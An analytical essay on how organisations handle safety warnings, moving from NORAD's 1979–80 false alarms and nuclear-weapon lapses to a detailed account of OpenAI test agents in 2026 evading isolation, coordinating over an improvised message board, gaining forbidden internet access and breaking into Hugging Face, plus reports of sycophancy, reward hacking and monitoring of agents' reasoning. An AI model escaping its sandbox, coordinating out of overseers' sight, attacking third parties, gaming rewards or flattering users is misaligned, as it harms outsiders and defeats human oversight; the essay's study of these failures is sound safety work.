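After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. He was right about that route, but the June alarm came through a device that assembled outgoing messages, which the ban did not cover.

However, the two alarms shared a weakness. False information that entered or arose in NORAD's computers could go straight to the other command posts, and NORAD's officers had no display of what they were sending. To check that the lines worked, NORAD also sent a constant stream of messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one wrong digit could turn a line check into a false warning. Anyone who had asked in November how else false data might leave the building could have found this weakness,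 but the ban addressed a narrower problem.

NORAD had seen part of the danger earlier. Its officers had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for "lack of funds", according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's 2012 collection. After November, funding was found, and approval for a separate test site took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The site cost $16 million and began work in September 1980, too late for the events of June.

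On 6 June, NORAD technicians found the fault by running the live system exactly as it had run three days earlier. Doing so made the false attack appear again at Strategic Air Command, and bomber crews again started their engines. A test had also caused a false alarm seven months earlier.

The investigators then blamed the 46-cent chip, though they could not make it fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence in Brown's report. In Sagan's view, blaming a cheap part or a careless individual let officials avoid asking why the command system was so easy to mislead.

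The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, did examine the organisation. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a computer programme with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers over its protests. These were so unsuitable for handling live data that NORAD had to spend nearly $3 million a year adapting the software. In a little over five years, that spending would equal the cost of the separate test site, a comparison that a single agent with one budget would have made. Converting the software would normally take one year but took almost six, and the whole programme was five years late.

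Hart and Goldwater partly blamed slow purchasing rules for the outdated equipment. The GAO disagreed, because buying the computers had taken 34 months, which was normal, and the delays came later. It found no evidence that purchasing had caused either alarm, and traced both to poor procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. Bad management explains why NORAD had a weak system, but the GAO did not show that better management would have caught the faulty chip.

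NORAD did learn from the alarms. It had launched fighters in November but did not do so in June. After June, it stopped using attack messages to check its lines, added a display of everything it sent, and compared each message with the original before sending it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check the sensors before alerting crews. Warning systems went on producing false reports after 1980, but Blair, cited by the Archive, says that these no longer led to alert measures.

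The larger repairs went badly. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events were continuing and that the system still used incompatible computers. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that the Air Force had spent almost eight years on five modernisation programmes without getting any phase into operation. In 1991 the GAO found that the programmes' cost was at least $360 million more than Congress had been told, and that the Air Force was postponing some requirements to stay on budget. The operator quickly and effectively fixed what had just failed, but was much slower to fix the arrangement that had allowed the failure.

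### How close did the alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had corrected the computers' mistakes. But in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two assessments differ partly over what counts as a dangerous reaction. The senators thought it prudent to start a bomber's engines, because a bomber on the ground might have only minutes to escape. But Soviet observers could have mistaken this for preparation to attack. After the November alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

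Officers had good statistical reasons to doubt a warning. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences about detected objects that might have threatened North America. If the chance of a real attack that year was 1 in 1,000, only about 1 in 78,000 such conferences would have been about a real attack. Long experience of harmless alarms protected against a mistaken launch, but it could also have made crews disbelieve a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have recognised a real attack that arrived just after a burst of nonsensical data.

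The best-known case of an officer doubting a warning occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the country's new warning satellites when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

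Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning in that tense year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five lowers the chance of an attack to about 1 in 50,000. Petrov later described his judgement as closer to an even bet.

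Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handed. He could not launch anything, and a report of an attack would have gone to commanders who could check it against ground radars, which would have shown nothing. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a satellite warning alone would have led to a launch. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks before, and Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Petrov probably removed one of several steps towards a disaster, but nobody knows how many were left.

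The evidence of danger is weaker still for the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995. Scientists launched it to study the northern lights, but it looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. However, relations with the United States were good, a first strike was unlikely to consist of a single missile, and within minutes the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Yeltsin also had a reason to look commanding, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya. The failure to pass on the notice is well established, but the claim that Yeltsin came close to launching depends heavily on his own remark.

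### When an officer departs from procedure

Petrov's decision may be consistent with the rational-actor assumption, although an organisation that is safe only when someone disregards the computer's warning does not seem to be carrying out a plan. In Peter Feaver's terms, Petrov was working rather than shirking, because he did what his leaders would have wanted if they had known what he knew. A rational leader might deliberately leave room for such judgement. U.S. Air Force safety rules leave some by letting a commander depart from a specific rule in an emergency, but they do not let a commander use a nuclear weapon until an authentic order arrives.

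The same freedom also weakens deterrence. In the example of states A and B, B's president found an attack attractive once he thought that A's crews would seldom obey a launch order. A state therefore wants officers who will question a doubtful warning but obey a genuine order, and it has to choose and train them before it knows which they will face.

Whether the system deserves credit for an officer's good judgement depends on what other officers would have done in his place. If nearly everyone with Petrov's training would have called the alarm false, the Soviet forces deserve credit for the training. If most would have reported an attack, the outcome depended a good deal on who was on duty. Petrov leaned towards the second view, saying that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey, while he had a civilian education.

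The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that officials and scholars attribute too many escapes to good control rather than luck, and so become overconfident about managing the next crisis. By luck he means whatever prevented an explosion but lay outside anyone's control, including failed controls and acts of disobedience that helped prevent one.

One objection to his claim is that luck can explain every escape, because almost any event has some cause that nobody controlled. The claim is more useful when applied to particular safeguards. In November 1979, officers discovered that the attack was false through separate lines from the sensors, which engineers had installed for this purpose, so luck had little to do with the discovery. Luck mattered more in that nothing else happened that morning to make the attack seem credible. Sagan points out that a Soviet missile test at the same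 moment, or a serious crisis with Moscow, could have made officers much readier to believe their screens.

### Three lapses in peacetime

False warnings are rare and frightening, which may help keep people alert. Most nuclear work is repetitive, and the official inquiries into three more recent cases show how people treat safety rules when little seems to be happening.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 that was to take them to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. The missiles should all have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The plane stood overnight without the special guard such weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next day and stood there for hours more before anyone noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, the Air Force did not know that the weapons were missing.

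Several people were supposed to check the missiles. The Air Force's inquiry found that crews had skipped checks and replaced the official schedule with their own informal one. The aircraft's navigator examined only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the harmless ones. Several safeguards failed for the same reason, because each person could assume that someone earlier had looked. A Defense Science Board review found that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining throughout the Air Force since the end of the Cold War. The pattern closely matches Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, because people had got used to ignoring written standards.

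The Air Force removed four commanders from their posts. In June 2008, after it emerged that the military had also shipped nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles to Taiwan by mistake, the defense secretary dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its most senior general. Despite these dismissals, three officers at Minot fell asleep a month later while they held launch-code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force took them off missile duty, docked their pay, and disciplined six more officers, including two squadron commanders.

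At Malmstrom in Montana, the problem was an incentive. In January 2014, investigators looking into illegal drugs found that missile officers were sharing answers to their monthly tests. KCRW's *Cheating Scandal Rocks Air Force Nuclear Missile Crews* reports that 34 officers immediately lost access to the controls of 150 missiles. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, 92 officers eventually lost their certification. Nine commanders lost their jobs, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

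The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of the officers who cheated could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers believed anything below 100 would hurt their careers. The secretary of the Air Force, Deborah Lee James, called this a climate of "undue stress and fear". Principal-agent theory explains the cheating well. Officers protected their careers at little apparent risk, and the Air Force lost the information the tests were meant to provide. It responded by making the tests pass or fail, which removed the reason to cheat for a perfect score.

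In the third case, on 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile without a warhead flew into Pakistan, another nuclear state, and came down more than 100 kilometres inside the country, killing nobody. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August its air force announced that an inquiry had found three officers mainly responsible because they had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. The government later told a court that the crew had moved the missile by road with its connectors still attached to the launch equipment. One of the dismissed officers replied that he had been trained only for maintenance, not for operations.

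If he is right, dismissing him would not prepare the next crew any better. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation and has not published its inquiry in full, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay mainly with three people or with how the squadron worked.

### What the safety record can show

There has never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, although the Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In some of them the conventional explosives went off, including those in two bombs at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and in all four bombs aboard the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, so the weapons' one-point safety design worked in both of these harsh, unplanned tests.

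A record without accidental explosions is stronger evidence of safety for a single weapon than for a whole arsenal. A country that keeps 20,000 weapons for 50 years accumulates a million weapon-years. If none explodes by accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3 in a million per weapon per year. For all 20,000 weapons together, the bound is about 6 per cent a year. Showing that the true risk is much lower therefore requires engineering evidence, such as the separate tests of each link.

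Corrections built into equipment have lasted better than those that depend on habit. A Minuteman crew still can't enable its missiles without a code from outside. But at Minot, airmen could skip a check whenever the work seemed routine, and new rules worked only if the next crew was willing to follow them. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, after the reforms that followed Minot, ranging from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. The total alone doesn't show whether crews were careless or had become more willing to report incidents.

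Equipment also wears out. In September 2025 the GAO reported that the Air Force might have to keep its Minuteman missiles in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, because their replacement is late. The report covers ageing parts and does not measure whether crews follow their rules more closely than they did in 2007 or 2014. To find that out, inspectors would have to arrive without notice and compare what crews do with what their manuals require.

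## Was the risk accepted or overlooked? OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for six weeks, so the case is a good test of whether an operator accepts a danger or fails to recognise it. Outsiders have only records and testimony from afterwards, whereas inspectors who arrive unannounced can see how people treat safety rules before anything goes wrong.

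### What staff noticed

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 dates the main decisions. The company intended most of the agents to work separately, and many to work without internet access.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | No reported action |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alarm to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
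| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | They shut the service down, closed the known routes, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack | OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and told Hugging Face |

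The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But two groups of its staff had already come across a message board, one in May and one in June. The people handling the outage therefore apparently lacked information that others in the company had, like the manager of the chemical plant when nobody brought her the technician's log.

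It is harder to say why the information didn't reach those leaders. OpenAI mentions "an internal team" and "on-call response staff", but doesn't explain what the staff were thinking in June or whether the team reported what it saw in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially no reasoning by employees. This is a serious gap, because a calculated risk and an oversight can produce the same timeline.

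### "Could" or "should"?

In the report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that the same signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's verdict with the word "could", which means only that an earlier response was possible, and calls the verdict careful. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes it with "should", which concedes that staff had enough information to act and fell short of what the company expected of them.

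The stronger wording is probably closer to what OpenAI's investigators concluded, though the difference may be an accident of drafting. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own fault, and the blog post also admits that weaknesses in responding to early warnings and passing them on contributed to the incident.

The changes OpenAI announced suggest the same conclusion. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued while its agents were doing something nobody had authorised. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Morton Thiokol's engineers needed the same arrangement on the evening before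 Challenger's launch.

### Did executives trade safety for speed?

The best evidence that OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk comes from a New York Times report of 29 September. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman describe emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protection.

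Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security. In the comments the newspaper printed, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, kept both employees anonymous because they had no permission to speak. Its reporters saw messages containing the warnings, so the account of the warnings doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' answers or learned of them from the employees.

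The warning also matches a gap that OpenAI has admitted. The company has software that scans an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the breach, this software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the version available in June might have missed more.

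The release date is a weaker part of the explanation. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI (2026) stated in a 28 July update that no model planned for an upcoming release had helped to attack Hugging Face. A launch deadline could still have mattered if executives decided not to monitor tests in general because monitoring would delay other models, since the prototype would then have gone unmonitored too. Somebody would need to read the full emails to know which tests they were about.

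Other employees describe a similar preference for speed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before late 2022. Some thought managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. These warnings make it more believable that executives would put speed first, but they were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology and do not show that anyone expected the company's own agents to attack somebody else. A spokeswoman responded that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

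In November, California sued OpenAI. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese summary of NBC News reporting, describes the state's claim that OpenAI deliberately tested risky models in an insecure environment, ignored warning signs and misled the public. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the state's description at a conference later that month and called the breach a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

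One detail from OpenAI's timeline supports him. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and three days later it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents were probably involved. If OpenAI's leaders had already suspected the agents, they would have had little reason to spend those three days asking about the company's own data.

The leaders therefore probably didn't know about the attack while it was happening, but they may still have knowingly accepted the danger of running tests with too little monitoring. A company can accept a general risk without anyone imagining the particular accident that follows. But before calling it a calculated risk, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had estimated how likely a serious escape was, and no public document contains such an estimate.

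### An alarm during a hacking test

The advice of 27 June seems more understandable if the on-call staff were following a routine. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so its behaviour will often resemble a real attack and set off alarms. Staff who had traced an alarm to a test might reasonably have thought they had explained it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a test needlessly costs $50,000 and letting a real escape continue costs $20 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above 1 in 400. If only 1 in 1,000 such alarms signals an escape, carrying on has an expected cost of $20,000 and is the better choice. Now suppose the staff also know that another team saw agents on the internet without permission in May. If this raises the chance to 1 in 20, carrying on has an expected cost of $1 million, and they should stop the test. Staff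 who weigh the costs correctly can therefore still give the wrong advice if they haven't heard what the other team saw.

This defence is only partly convincing, because the staff had found more than a noisy alarm. They had discovered that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. Even without knowing what had happened in May, they had reason to ask whether the isolation still worked.

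Routine explains the response of 5 to 7 July better. After an ordinary break-in, a security team removes the intruder, changes the passwords, repairs the weakness and reopens the system. OpenAI's responders did all this within about two days, and also reported the weakness to the maker of the faulty software. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and when the company resumed its tests, it put agents of the same kind back to work on the same kind of task. In Allison's terms, OpenAI applied a programme written for a standard situation to a new one.

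OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it now says it is strengthening both the plan and "how we put it into practice". So staff may have had two procedures to choose from, one for break-ins and one for misbehaving models. Bendor and Hammond ask whether anyone could have predicted which rule an organisation would apply. Here that would have been fairly easy. The first sign of trouble on 4 July was an outage and the next was a security alarm, so the people who dealt with outages and break-ins were likely to handle the incident in their usual way.

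### A repair that left the danger in place

NORAD's two false warnings were almost seven months apart, but OpenAI's second failure came a day after the tests resumed. Narrow repairs are tempting in any organisation, but Perrow's theory offers a further reason why OpenAI's repair failed: the tests had connections that the people repairing them may not have known about.

Agents in separate tests shared an internal service that supplied them with software, so one agent's actions could affect the others. Training and testing were also connected. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained during the weeks when the earlier one existed. The company later found that its training had sometimes rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to try them again. Clearing the old board could not remove anything the models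 had learned from using it. To see the problem, a responder in July would have had to know what happened in a different team's training run in May.

The safeguards were also linked. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections it applies to released models because it wanted the tests to reveal everything the models could do. The software that reads agents' reasoning wasn't running either. Each omission had its own explanation, but together they left little other protection if the isolation of the tests failed.

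Even so, the breach is a poor example of a normal accident. In Perrow's purest cases, failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, whereas OpenAI's staff saw agents evade their restrictions in May, June and July. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also cites media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one.

People had time to step in. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, 43 days after the first sighting on 26 May. They took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, but even 13 hours is long enough to stop a test if an alarm reaches somebody who is allowed to stop it. Hidden connections can't explain why nobody halted the tests in June, although they help to explain why the July repair failed.

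### Had escapes become ordinary?

If OpenAI drifted in the way Barkett and colleagues suspect, it drifted from a clear standard, which was that agents without permission to use the internet should not reach it. Staff saw agents break that standard and let the work continue, and for six weeks nobody outside the company reported any harm.

There is some evidence that such events had become familiar. An employee told TIME magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", a remark quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026). Yet Altman recalls that a member of his security team wrote to him that they had never seen anything like the breach in their career. Both could be right if small escapes were common and a large one was new, which would resemble the history of the shuttle's O-rings.

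But Vaughan's explanation depends on the fact that NASA's engineers knew about the earlier damage, discussed it and took each safe return as a reason to fly again. No public record shows OpenAI's on-call staff arguing in June that the test could continue because the escape in May had done no harm. They may not have known about it. If so, several teams each treated an incident as if it were the first, which is structural secrecy without normalisation.

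The California case may help to settle this. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. If many of these incidents came before July and the same managers reviewed them, Vaughan's explanation becomes much stronger. But if most came later, or OpenAI found them only when it searched its old records, they are weak evidence of what people had got used to.

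Each explanation can account for part of the case, because different people made the decisions. Executives may have knowingly accepted weak monitoring to move faster. The on-call staff in June probably treated an unusual event as an ordinary one, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July lacked information that others had. They could have made these decisions without sharing a plan or even knowing what the others had decided.

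### Agents, managers or culture

Much of the public argument has been about whether to call the agents "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that this language hides decisions by managers, who set the agents' goals and limits. In their view, investigators who start with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also calls the rogue story a distraction from the real problem.

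OpenAI's blog post gives some grounds for concern. Its description of "dangerous actions that no human directed" is accurate but doesn't identify who allowed the tests to continue. The main independent review, by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks) and Redwood Research (a safety research organisation), doesn't settle this either. According to METR's summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days and concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They therefore learned much more about the agents than about the decisions in May and June. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked.

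Their own timeline is less careful. They count 64 days of failures, from 26 May until OpenAI found the last running copy of the model on 29 July, but only the first 46 came before the attack on Hugging Face began. They write that staff "ignored" the first signs, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the team reported them. Under 27 June, they mention about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. Those figures appear to come from METR's review, which mostly covered July, so the on-call staff probably saw fewer agents and messages.

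These mistakes don't damage the main point. The company is still responsible for the conditions of the test even if an agent's behaviour is new and surprising. Investigators need to study both the behaviour and the conditions, since they can't judge whether managers took reasonable precautions without knowing what the agents could do.

David Robinson blames OpenAI's habits more than any particular decision. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its safeguards after it finds problems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". If each of 12 launches had a 5 per cent chance of a serious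 failure that nobody could detect beforehand, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent. A company can learn from such failures only while they remain small enough to recover from, and Robinson thinks they are growing as the models improve.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Robinson wants AI developers to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. High-reliability researchers would mostly agree, though Perrow would add that the layers can fail together or create new hazards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found it next to impossible because everything was moving so fast. OpenAI replied that it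 continues to strengthen its safety practices.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defend the method that Robinson criticises. Altman argues that some risks appear only when people use a system in the real world, so gradual release is the only known way to make the technology safe. Brockman thinks it would be far more frightening to build a system in isolation and switch it on only once it was complete. This is a reasonable defence of releasing products in stages, but the breach began in an internal test that was supposed to have no contact with outsiders. OpenAI could have monitored that test more closely, or stopped it in June, without giving up gradual release.

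Whether staff stop the next test depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that he had also spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He believes this was why he lost his job.

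OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. The News International's *Fired OpenAI researchers warn of ‘suspicious’ dismissals after AI safety warnings* reports that Wang lost her job after accessing an executive's email account, although she had earlier asked the company to remove her access. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", which goes too far while the reasons are disputed.

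The dismissals came months after the decisions of May to July, so they can't explain those decisions, but they could affect later ones. The Navy praises a junior sailor who stops a landing, even if he turns out to be wrong. Balesni says his former colleagues have become afraid to discuss safety openly. If he is right, an engineer who sees an agent somewhere it shouldn't be may keep quiet, whatever OpenAI's new rules allow her to do.

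## Do AI developers change course when the costs change?

The Hugging Face breach raised the expected cost of carelessness for every AI developer. OpenAI faced investigations and a lawsuit, and its rivals could see that the same might happen to them. If developers weigh costs, we would expect them to have become more careful after the breach, as small Texas drillers did when they had to buy bonds. If they follow routines or drift, we would expect them to have changed late, fixed only part of the problem, or done nothing until someone was harmed.

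The Texas law was a cleaner test because it raised the cost of an accident for small firms without changing what they knew about their wells. After the breach, developers faced higher costs but also learned that their models were more dangerous than they had thought. Suppose, with invented figures, that before July OpenAI put the chance that an escaped agent would attack somebody at 1 in 1,000, and the cost of such an attack at $1 billion. The expected cost of an escape was then $1 million, which would not justify a pause costing $100 million. If the breach raised the chance to 1 in 20 and the cost to $4 billion, the expected cost rose to $200 million and the pause was worthwhile. Neither change alone would have justified the pause, and an outsider who sees only the pause can't tell how much each contributed.

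### Two cases from 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

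A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how OpenAI came to release the update. The company had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It combined this with several other changes that had each looked good on their own. The automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

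OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began a full withdrawal on 28 April, so it reacted quickly once the harm was visible. Before the launch, its testers, like Morton Thiokol's engineers, had a doubt but too little data to prove it. The metrics that favoured launching were also misleading, because people who try a flattering model will naturally like it. OpenAI chose deliberately, but it relied on measurements that could not reveal the main harm. It promised that in future it would block a launch on its testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good.

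Competition seems to have shortened safety tests in the same period. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers who once had months to look for dangerous abilities now had days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If the report is right, OpenAI did respond to a change in costs, spending less time on safety tests because delay had become more expensive.

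### Five decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions in 2026 about how much speed to give up for safety:

| Decision | Trigger | Cost to the developer | Duration | Did harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (February) | Concern about competitors | None at once; it avoids the cost of a future pause | Open-ended | No |
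| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations (summer) | Its models had entered real computer systems during tests | Not stated | Over by 31 August | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model was exceptionally good at hacking | "Great cost and delays" to research | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A model gained limited internet access | Not stated | 11 days | None reported from this escape |
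| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised | A planned October release | Permanent; a successor came out on 17 November | None reported from this model |

The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its models' work, which it estimates uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself. Because that expense recurs, it is better evidence of a change in priorities than a two-week pause.

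According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that these measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. On 7 August it had concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the framework then calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI stopped because of this rule, it kept an expensive promise before Astra had harmed anyone. But the breach was only weeks old, and OpenAI did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September, after the largest run had restarted.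 The timing doesn't show whether the rule alone would have stopped the training.

The September pause is more informative, because OpenAI had taken no reported action after a similar escape in May. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had become much readier to stop and did so without waiting for an outsider to get hurt, but it had needed the July breach to reach that point.

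The September escape also exposed a limit to the August repairs. OpenAI had said it was designing its new controls so that a single compromised service would not by itself open a route to the internet. About a month later, a configuration error opened such a route. The company was still moving work to the new system, so the model may have escaped from a part the repairs had not reached.

OpenAI's July repair had been as narrow as NORAD's in 1979, but for the next one the company looked for other ways its models could get out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building "an offline world" for the models. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of it, and they found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services.

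### What Anthropic did before anyone was harmed

Some of Anthropic's decisions suggest that developers can act before harm is visible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the training tasks.

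In April Anthropic voluntarily stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. The company had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and staff could not keep up with the warnings. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty and put them back only after repairs. Around the same time it also voluntarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.

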